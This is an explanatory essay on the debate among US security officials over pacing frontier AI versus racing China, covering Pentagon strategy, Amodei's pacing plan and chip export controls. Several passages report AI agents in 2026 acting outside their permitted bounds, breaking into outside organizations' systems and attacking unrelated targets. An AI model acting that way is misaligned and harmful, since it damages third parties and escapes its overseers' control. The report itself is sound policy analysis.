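# National security officials on restraining frontier AI or racing China

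## Who the officials are and what restraint means

American military, intelligence and diplomatic officials disagree about how fast the United States should build the most capable artificial intelligence. Some want to build it as quickly as they can, with precautions, so that China does not build it first. Others, including some who retired from very senior posts, think at least one form of it is too dangerous for any country to build yet. Participants on both sides often assume that most of the security establishment favors acceleration. That may be true of official policy, of officials' private beliefs, or of both. Policy is documented in orders, budgets and strategies, while private beliefs tend to become known after officials leave government, if at all.

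### The security establishment

The security establishment consists of the current and former officials who make or shape American defense, intelligence and foreign policy. The Defense Department, or Pentagon, is its largest part and buys AI for work ranging from logistics to targeting. The intelligence community has eighteen organizations, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The State Department negotiates with allies and with China. The Commerce Department writes the export rules that determine which chips Chinese companies may buy. In the White House, the National Security Council staff try to reconcile the departments' positions before a question reaches the president.

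Congress has also created commissions. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence worked from 2018 to 2021 under Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports every year. Think tanks such as RAND do research under government contract, and the government is the main funder of some of their research centers.

Some of these people can speak more freely than others. Serving officials speak for an administration. They can argue in private, but one who contradicts the president in public risks being fired, and a commissioned officer who uses contemptuous words about the president commits an offense under military law. Their speeches are therefore good evidence of the administration's policy but weak evidence of what they themselves think.

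Retired officials can dissent, within limits. Former intelligence officers must clear writing about their old work with their agency for the rest of their lives. Their knowledge also goes out of date, and AI changes within months. Some have new employers to consider. Paul Nakasone, who ran the National Security Agency until February 2024, joined the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that June. Outside scholars are the freest to speak, but most of them see no classified material, and they too have funders to consider.

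Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, was deputy director for the Treasury Department's committee that screens foreign investment for security risks. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that users abroad had tried to get help with research that could aid in building biological weapons. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin remarked that he and his colleagues had worried about exactly this kind of misuse when he was in government. Former officials like Martin can provide evidence of opinion inside an agency, though this account is one man's recollection.

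### Some terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people at most cognitive work, and superintelligence would far exceed them at nearly all of it.

The word "superintelligence" now has a second meaning in Washington. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for all AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). He also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). A federal memo on "Super Intelligence" may therefore be about software as simple as a program that sorts mail. People who want superintelligence banned use the word in its older, narrower sense.

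Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run models, usually measured in arithmetic operations. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report any model that they trained with more than 10^26 operations (Trump revoked the order in January 2025). A good chip that year could do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so a run of that size would have kept about 29,000 chips busy for 100 days. Compute appeals to people who want to control AI because inspectors can count chips and find data centers, which they can't do with ideas. But developers keep learning to get the same ability out of less compute, so a fixed threshold lets through increasingly capable models.

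Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot bring them back under it. An AI system that misbehaves, even badly, does not meet this definition if its operators then switch it off.

The political scientist John Herz introduced the term "security dilemma" in 1950. It describes a situation in which one state's steps to protect itself make a rival less secure and the rival responds in kind, even if neither wants a conflict. Suppose the United States builds an AI system to find flaws in its own software so that it can repair them. Chinese officers will notice that the same system can find flaws in Chinese software. They build one too, and American officers take this as proof that they were right to start.

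### What brought the question to a head in 2026

In several incidents in July and August 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) acted outside their permitted bounds, and some broke into outside organizations' computer systems. Martin wrote that OpenAI had "effectively lost control of its technology" in the best known incident. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that people contained the intrusion and OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model involved, so the incident did not meet the strict definition of loss of control.

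On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement to the American government. They worried that the companies may be close to automating AI research. AI systems would then do much of the work of designing their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories asked the government to support international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The list of signatories began with 1,134 names and now has 1,386. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) already put the number at nearly 1,400 on September 15.

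The signatories asked for the means to slow down later, and did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text as companies. In *STATEMENT*, Gottheimer (2026), a Democratic member of the House from New Jersey, supported the request on August 4 and called for mandatory rules, above all where national security is at stake.

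Critics objected at once, and The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collected their arguments. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down. Others suspected that large companies wanted rules to keep smaller ones out. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the signatories' own firms "could just stop."

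The usual answer to Sinofsky is that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, a comparison that both Martin and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) drew. Suppose two labs can each slow down or race, and each would rather both slowed than both raced. A lab gains by racing if its rival slows, and falls behind by slowing if its rival races. Racing is the better choice in either case, so both race and end up with the outcome they liked less. Only an outside party that can check on and bind both labs can change these incentives. This answer is fair, but a company can still take steps that would put it at less of a disadvantage without waiting for its rivals.

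In September, Amodei (2026) went further than the July statement, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was that, in the best-known incident, a swarm of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better behaved, could take over machines across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, a forecast nobody can check yet.

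He also explained why he saw little value in a pause in 2023, when activists first asked for one. The models were then too weak to deceive or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have had little to study. Today's models show plenty of what can go wrong, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order. In the first, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, to verify its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone. In the second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law prevents this. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that anyone can verify compliance.

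Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who controls the AI company xAI, both backed the call in principle within a day or so, but most of the work of carrying it out remained. Leicht pointed out that the industry had no standard for what counts as paced research, which could mean a limit on what models can do or on how much compute goes into new ones. Singer added that the science of verification is at an early stage. Anthropic and OpenAI also had a financial incentive not to slow down, since both were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars.

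Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted much of Amodei's diagnosis but objected to his role in prescribing the remedy. Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow, and Karpf asked whether the industry should police itself at all. For now it largely does, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that the White House settled at the end of September for an accord in which six companies promised voluntary controls. China's foreign ministry had by then dismissed Amodei's call as fearmongering.

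### A ladder of restraint

"Restraint" can mean anything from a rule about one weapon to a worldwide ban. It helps to rank the measures roughly by how much AI development they would hold back.

1. Limits on particular uses leave development alone and govern what people do with the result. In a 2012 directive the Pentagon required designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."
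2. Testing before release lets someone examine a model before the public gets it. Amodei has floated an agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power to halt a dangerous release.
3. Chip controls deny a rival the hardware. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of many of the machines that make them.
4. Pacing means running frontier research below its maximum speed without stopping it. Under Amodei's plan companies would go on training models, but would take the time to make each one safe and have outsiders confirm it.
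5. A compute limit is a legal ceiling on the compute that a developer may use to train a model, or a threshold above which the developer needs permission. In 2024 Gladstone AI, a consultancy under contract to the State Department, recommended that Congress set a ceiling of this kind.
6. Prohibition is a ban on building superintelligence until stated conditions are met. The signatories of a statement that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released in October 2025 wanted such a ban to last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be safe, and strong public support for it.

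An official can support one form of restraint and reject the next, because each requires a further belief. To support a limit on autonomous weapons, a general need only think that people should make some decisions. To support testing, an official needs some confidence that testers can find the danger. Pacing makes sense only to someone who thinks that extra time improves safety and that the American lead is long enough to give up some of it. Supporting a compute limit also requires believing that cheats can be caught, at home and in China. To support prohibition, an official must also think that nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely and that waiting is worth the benefits the world would forgo.

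Amodei wants both to slow frontier AI and to hold China back. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposed legislation with a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. It called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because Amodei thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He backs three bills aimed at China, which *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Martin explained the preference for pacing differently. He thinks people in the industry believe that if a technology can be invented, someone eventually will invent it. On that view, an indefinite pause is impractical, but slowing development a little might give safeguards time to catch up.

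Chip controls fit awkwardly on the ladder because they mainly bind Chinese developers, while every other measure on it binds American ones. An official who wants the United States to go as fast as possible can strongly support them, so counting them as restraint would mean that some of Washington's strongest advocates of racing China favor restraint. To a lesser extent, the same is true of use limits and testing. An official may support all three and still oppose any slowing of American development as a whole, a position best described as acceleration with safeguards. Whether most of the security establishment favors acceleration therefore depends a good deal on which measures count as restraint.

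## The official case for moving fast with safeguards

Acceleration with safeguards has been official American policy under presidents of both parties, though they have disagreed about how much the safeguards matter. The strongest version of the argument is that AI will strongly influence which countries are militarily and economically powerful, and that China will keep developing it whatever the United States does. A pause would restrain only the countries that observed it. Falling behind is itself dangerous, because a country that lags would face systems it can't match and may not understand. Engineers can add safeguards as they build, so the United States would lose a great deal by slowing down and gain little.

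### How the argument took shape

Much of this case appears in the March 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The commissioners thought the United States was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They expected American forces to need AI even for defense, because cyberattacks and drone swarms would come too fast for people to counter alone. They also wanted thorough testing of AI systems and asked the government to affirm publicly that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons.

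It is easier to show that AI is useful to a military than that it will decide wars. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* gives some routine examples. AI can help draft contracts in hours instead of weeks, and it already predicts when some Air Force planes will need maintenance. These uses don't win wars, but the official argument doesn't require certainty that AI will be decisive. If there is even a fair chance that it will, a government has good reason not to come second.

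In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published the first prominent call for a pause. Its open letter asked AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, replied in May at an intelligence conference in St. Louis. Some people had advocated "taking a knee for six months," he said, and his answer was "No." Demarest (2023) reported in *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* that he thought a pause risked ceding the lead to China or Russia.

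Sherman ruled out a pause at the Defense Department and in the intelligence community, but the letter concerned companies that trained the largest models. A pause by those companies would have delayed models that the Pentagon might later buy, though it would not necessarily have stopped any of the 685 or more AI projects that a federal watchdog had counted there in early 2021.

His reason remains the main objection to a pause. From outside the building, training a model looks much like other data center work, so a government that stopped would have trouble knowing whether its rival had stopped too. This is a strong objection to a pause by the United States alone, or to a treaty that nobody can check. It is weaker against the last step of Amodei's plan, which depends on verification, but it applies to the earlier step, in which only companies in democracies would slow down.

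The Trump administration centered its July 2025 AI Action Plan on the idea that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, summarized the plan's strategy for winning as leaving the companies alone. But the plan also had the government evaluate frontier models for national security risks and support research on controlling them.

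China's present behavior makes it reasonable to expect that it will not stop. Klare quoted Michael Sulmeyer, a former assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, who thinks Beijing may be closer than many policymakers hope to its own version of Mythos. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because of the model's skill at finding software flaws. But Sulmeyer was describing China as it acts while it can see the United States racing, so his evidence is less relevant to how China would respond to an American offer to slow down together.

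Officials fear falling behind partly because they distrust the competitors who would then lead. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, accused competitors of using AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties." Officials also fear not understanding the technology, since an agency that lacks the newest models will struggle to find out what an enemy could do with similar ones. Two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, assessed the memorandum in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, wrote that the government relies on a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from."

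This is a good argument for the government to adopt AI faster but a weaker one for companies to develop it faster, and officials often conflate the two. The June memorandum told agencies to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Faster purchasing would close that gap, and slower development of frontier models would, if anything, make it easier to close.

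The argument depends mostly on the claim that engineers can add safeguards while developing AI quickly, although officials talk much more about China. If engineers can do this, there is little reason to slow down, even if China would slow down too. If they can't, China's refusal to stop leaves the United States to choose between falling behind and being the first to build something it cannot control.

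The claim is plausible for most of what the military does with AI. An office can start using a program that drafts contracts, notice its mistakes and correct them, and it will probably learn more this way than by waiting. The method fails if the first serious mistake can't be undone, or if new models arrive faster than testers can examine the old ones. Good evidence of either problem at the frontier would defeat the official case as its supporters usually make it. The summer's best-known incident gives some support to both sides, because people contained OpenAI's agents, but only after the agents had broken into another organization's systems.

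### Safeguards as a condition, safeguards as friction

President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 treated safeguards as the condition for fast adoption. It warned that the United States could lose ground to its rivals if agencies did not adopt AI quickly. The accompanying framework banned some uses, including any that would remove people from a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For riskier uses that it allowed, agencies had to assess the dangers, test the system in realistic conditions and monitor it afterwards. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argued that such rules would speed up adoption, because officials tend not to use a system if they are unsure whether it is safe.

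Admiral Frank Bradley, who commands American special operations forces, reasons in a similar way. He can imagine a future in which AI determines the targets, but he said in remarks carried by SecurityWeek that people must first have confidence that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered."

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took a different position in the AI strategy he signed on January 9, 2026, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The strategy called for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, to become an "AI-first" force. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) describes it as the Pentagon's third AI-acceleration strategy in four years.

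Hegseth did not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for making a system pursue the goals its developers intend. If he meant that, he accepted that some military AI would not reliably do what its makers want. In a bureaucracy, the word can also mean agreement among offices, and the surrounding paragraph is about learning speed and adoption rates, so he may only have been telling his staff to stop waiting for everyone to agree.

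Hegseth was clearer in a sentence about eliminating blockers, where he listed "test and evaluation and certification" alongside contracting and hiring. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding," which suggests that he counted testing among the obstacles. He wanted officials to approach trade-offs about risk "as if we were at war." He also ordered them to track how fast the main projects moved, how much people used AI, how it affected missions and how objective the models were, but the public text includes no order to count errors or accidents.

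There are good reasons for this impatience. Before a program can run on a military network, it needs an authorization to operate. Getting one can take many months, and much of the paperwork has little to do with whether an AI model behaves well. Hegseth also believed that models were becoming "smarter and more robust every day." If he was right, a long delay leaves troops with worse and possibly less reliable software. But the strategy's goal was to have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, when people know least about their faults.

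The table compares the 2024 and January 2026 documents with the June 2026 memorandum. Some of the differences arise because a president's orders to every security agency and a secretary's instructions to one department serve different purposes.

| | October 2024 memorandum and framework | January 2026 Pentagon strategy | June 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Agencies test riskier uses before fielding them; a civilian institute offers developers voluntary tests of new models | Testing and certification appear in a list of things to unblock | "Rigorous" testing; security agencies must submit standard methods within 120 days |
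| Exceptions | An agency's chief AI officer may waive a safeguard for a particular system, in writing | A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that is not in a statute | Waivers of up to a year for contractors that agencies would otherwise drop |
| Forbidden uses | A list of banned uses | No list; AI contracts must allow "any lawful use" | Censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance |
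| Human control | Oversight and training for people who run riskier systems | No general rule | Systems must be "steerable, and controllable"; commanders remain accountable |
| Suppliers' own limits | No general rule against them | No usage policies that may limit lawful military applications | No company may be able to disable a system; agencies drop firms that repeatedly act against the policy |

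The 2024 presidential memorandum stayed formally in force until the June memorandum replaced it. For about five months, the Pentagon had a strategy for removing barriers while the earlier memorandum, which had created some of them, still applied.

Informed readers disagree about what the June memorandum did. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a decisive shift from governance toward speed. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, dismissed the memorandum's assurances about civil liberties as lip service. Klare saw growing caution. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, found "more continuity than change."

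Klare and Horowitz disagree partly because they compare the memorandum with different earlier policies. Klare compared it with Trump's 2025 directives, which had removed Biden's controls and put little in their place. Horowitz compared it with Biden's memorandum and found the same emphasis on holding human commanders responsible for what AI does. He was less sure that people would trust this White House to carry it out.

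On testing and human control, the June text is closer to the 2024 memorandum than to Hegseth's strategy. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed." But it replaced the long list of banned uses with a short one and, as Nguyen pointed out, moved the testing of models from a civilian standards body to the security agencies. According to Klare, an executive order of June 2 similarly let the National Security Agency decide which frontier models were advanced enough for a voluntary government review before release.

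The agencies probably do not have enough people to do all this testing. The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently checks whether weapons work. According to War on the Rocks, a defense commentary site, Hegseth cut the office's staff roughly in half in May 2025 and gave it seven days to make the change. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list, and it has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months. Another effort to build clearer testing processes lost staff to a government buyout program. War on the Rocks concluded that no part of the Pentagon can independently evaluate generative AI at the scale the department needs.

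This is a problem for the claim that safeguards can keep up. Engineers might still be able to add them quickly if the Pentagon hired more testers. But officials who argue for acceleration with safeguards describe a department that speeds up both, and since 2025 the Pentagon under Hegseth has sped up adoption while losing people who would check the results.

### How officials answered the calls for pacing

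Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed fears about AI at a defense industry conference on September 10, two days before Amodei published his September essay. Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had just left Anthropic, had warned that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Michael said it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" of such fears. He thought that the free market, cooperation within the industry and work with the government could reduce the harms, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026).

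Market pressure can discourage a company from selling a faulty product, but it does much less to address the prisoner's dilemma behind the race that Coxon had accused Anthropic and OpenAI of running. The cooperation Michael mentioned might help more, though he did not propose that companies cooperate to slow down.

Amodei's essay appeared on September 12, and President Trump rejected it the next day. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He allowed that the government could add guardrails, but thought "negative forces" were raising dangers that would not come about. Stanciuc (2026) observed in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that the call for a slowdown had come from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which together build most of the models the United States is using to race China.

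On September 14 Trump was less accommodating about guardrails. He wrote that the only one AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*, 2026). He had also boasted that the country was leading "by a lot." If he is right, the case against a modest slowdown gets weaker, because a country that is far ahead can give up some of its lead to work on safety and still be ahead.

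Vice President JD Vance sounded more worried. He said the administration was concerned, and he wanted to regulate "smartly." But he found it odd that AI companies were begging for regulation, and compared the situation to a Trojan horse. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States, and he preferred to let the companies lead in making AI safer.

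David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that the labs should "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, and that they should stop pretending they needed permission. He suspected them of worrying about lawsuits over a damaging cyberattack. His position is hard to reconcile with Trump and Johnson's argument. If slowing down would hand the race to China, the government should object even when the leading American labs do it voluntarily. Sacks also didn't address Amodei's reason for asking for government help, which was that competitors who agree to limit their progress may break antitrust law. Altman gave a partial reply that evening, writing that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law before it began work on safety.

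*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) found that Trump and his allies regarded the warnings as either overblown or self-serving. Only the first criticism, if true, is a reason to continue at full speed, because companies that fear lawsuits or want rules that burden their competitors may still be right about the danger.

Within the week, the Pentagon refused to slow down. Troy Meink, the secretary of the Air Force, told Politico that winning the AI race and staying ahead in it was probably among the most important things the United States had to do, for both military and economic reasons, and that the country could not lose. *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*, published in the Hungarian daily Népszava on September 17, relayed his remarks and explained the department's refusal by saying that a slower pace would give America's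 adversaries an opening.

Meink held this position well before September. In the Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy*, from April, he wrote, "The way forward is clear: we must accelerate," and said he expected every leader to dismantle barriers. At the end of that month, Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "we absolutely have to stay ahead" (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). The summer's incidents and the appeals from the labs do not seem to have changed how the Pentagon's leaders talk about AI. But Hegseth, Michael and Meink are all Trump appointees, and Bradley's remark suggests that at least some career officers put more weight on safeguards.

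Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, raised an objection that talk of a race does not address. He warned that an AI system could run loose and damage other systems at the Pentagon as easily as anywhere else. He thought the department can be very good at assessing risks but had so far avoided the responsibility.

The administration has acted somewhat more cautiously than its September statements suggest. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in early August that officials were working with AI companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers complained of an "ad-hoc" strategy. The accord on voluntary controls followed at the end of September. Both add safeguards without limiting the speed of development, as the official position calls for. But outsiders cannot judge how good the secret measures are, and companies can abandon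 the voluntary controls when a rival gets ahead.

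## Slowing China with chip controls, and how large a lead they buy

Many officials who oppose slowing American AI would gladly slow China's, mainly through chip controls. The government can impose these controls without Beijing's agreement, so even officials who would never trust a treaty can support them. The controls also suit people who disagree about what a lead is for. Hegseth wants to stay ahead in order to win, while Amodei would use part of the lead to make models safe.

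Jake Sullivan set out the aim in September 2022 at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt founded after his commission closed. The United States had long tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in chips. Sullivan said this was no longer enough and that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in the most advanced chips. Three weeks later the Commerce Department published its chip controls.

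Under the older approach, the chips that China could buy improved every year along with America's. Under a fixed performance limit, the chips China can buy stay capped while the best ones improve, so the gap grows even if nobody tightens the rules. Supporters also expected a lead in compute to compound. CNAS (2025), a defense think tank, explained that the country with more chips can train better models, deploy them more widely and run more of the experiments needed to develop the next models. It expected the gap between American and Chinese models to widen as the controls took hold.

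Anthropic linked chip controls to safety in a post that imagined two versions of 2028. It argued that the United States would have its best chance of engaging China on AI safety after defending its own compute advantage. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so it would gain from the controls whether or not they improved safety.

Critics reject the assumptions behind the controls. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traced the controls partly to the idea that governments can govern AI through compute, and described a wider belief in Washington that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, a lead of months is worth less, and the controls may mainly push China to build its own chip industry sooner.

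### What the controls cover

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. American companies such as Nvidia design them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* also lists Japan and Germany among the countries with an advantage in chipmaking machinery and plants. Washington can block China at several steps, but at most of them it needs an ally's help or legal authority over the ally's products. The foreign direct product rule provides that authority by extending American export law to goods that foreign companies make with American technology.

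For finished chips, the Commerce Department uses a score called total processing performance, which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. The 2022 rule covered chips that scored 4,800 or more and also had fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with legal versions that had slower connections. In 2023 the department dropped the connection test, and Nvidia designed another legal chip, the H20, which scores about 2,400. The H20 is slow at training but good at running trained models, because its memory is faster than that of the H100, which China may not buy.

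The controls on machinery and memory may matter more in the long run, because they limit what China can make for itself. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can't buy ASML's most advanced machines. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes SMIC's process as far behind the cutting edge, with lower yields and worse performance. The MATCH Act, one of the three bills Amodei backs, would further restrict China's access to chipmaking tools.

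### Where the controls leak

Smuggling is the best-known way that restricted chips reach China. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, says its data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached the country, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Chips have also leaked through manufacturing, since TSMC made components that ended up in Huawei's processors. House Democrats want records from the Megaspeed case, an investigation into the diversion of Nvidia chips through Singapore. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled the case.

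Until November 2026, a Chinese company could also rent restricted chips in another country and use them over the internet. The Commerce Department closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that exporters need a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million points of total processing performance. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit equals about 760 of them. Data centers that share work over a network count as one.

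A limit of 760 chips would stop a large training run but allow smaller jobs. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts the number of processors used to train GPT-4 at about 25,000, though these were older and slower, and cites estimates that training could take millions by 2030. A Chinese company might still rent several smaller batches of chips from operators whose data centers are not connected to one another.

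Enforcement requires knowing who the customers are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argued that the government can't know how China uses compute unless cloud companies identify their clients, as banks do. The new rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until February 17, 2027 to get a license or stop serving them.

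### The dispute over selling chips to China

Policy on chip sales to China has changed several times. The Trump administration stopped exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and let the company resume them in July, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. City Journal attributed the reversal to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had lobbied the president directly.

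In late July, twenty former officials and security experts wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asking him to stop H20 sales to China. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, was among them. They called the decision to allow the sales a strategic misstep and argued that the H20 was not out of date, because it runs trained models better than the H100. They expected such chips to be used in autonomous weapons and surveillance systems as well as consumer products.

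The next fight was over a more powerful chip, the B30A. *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025), from IFP, a think tank that favors strict controls, estimated that it was more than 12 times as powerful as the H20. The B30A would have offered half the performance of Nvidia's flagship at half the price, so a Chinese buyer could have matched the flagship by buying two. The administration did not approve it. In December 2025 Trump instead chose to allow sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing score. The following month, Pottinger told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that selling the H200 would speed up China's military modernization.

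Under Trump's arrangement, the chips went through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff (Technopolis News (2026), in *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*). Sales could have been large, and CFR estimated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. But in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Smuggled chips therefore probably did more for Chinese AI than the sales that former officials had protested.

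There is a reasonable case for selling chips to China. Huang called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country." Lutnick said the United States resumed sales to get China to ship materials that American supply chains depend on, according to SemiAnalysis. Supporters also want Chinese developers to keep using Nvidia's software, because developers who switch to Huawei's will improve it. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions*, written when the administration first blocked the H20, raised a broader objection to controls. It accepted that they might buy time but argued that the United States would gain more from attracting talent and investing in research.

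The trade argument is hard to judge from outside, because only the negotiators know what China would have done otherwise. The argument about Huawei is easier to test. Huawei can't make nearly enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so for now a ban on Nvidia's sales mostly leaves Chinese labs with fewer chips. A protected home market may help Huawei overcome its shortages, and the argument will be stronger if it does, because Huawei could then make the sales that Nvidia loses.

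Legal sales stopped in November 2026, mostly by Nvidia's own choice. Huang stepped down, and on November 17 the acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said Nvidia would stop selling the H200 in China. It had appointed its first board chair, Harvey Jones, who said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)).

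The government itself was divided. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people, that Kessler had been pressing his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Then BIS (2026), the bureau he oversees, announced that the remote-access rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely say that others wrote their rules, and the wording suggests that Commerce had lost an argument. Yet Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said days later that the older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

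At the start of December, the newest chips were off limits to China, Nvidia could sell the H200 there under license but was not doing so, and large rentals needed a license. This may not last. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* says Washington could still either bargain with China over technology or enforce the controls strictly, and predicts something in between.

### How far ahead the United States is

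"The lead" can mean the quality of the best models, total compute or the number of new chips each country can make. The American lead is modest in models, large in compute and enormous in chip production.

At Harvard in October 2026, Sullivan estimated the US lead in frontier models at about six months and said that staying ahead should not come at the expense of safety (The Harvard Crimson, *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, 2026). In November, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution estimated it at six to nine months (Freedom Frequency, *America and China*). Later that month, Ahmed wrote that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as controls tightened (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026).

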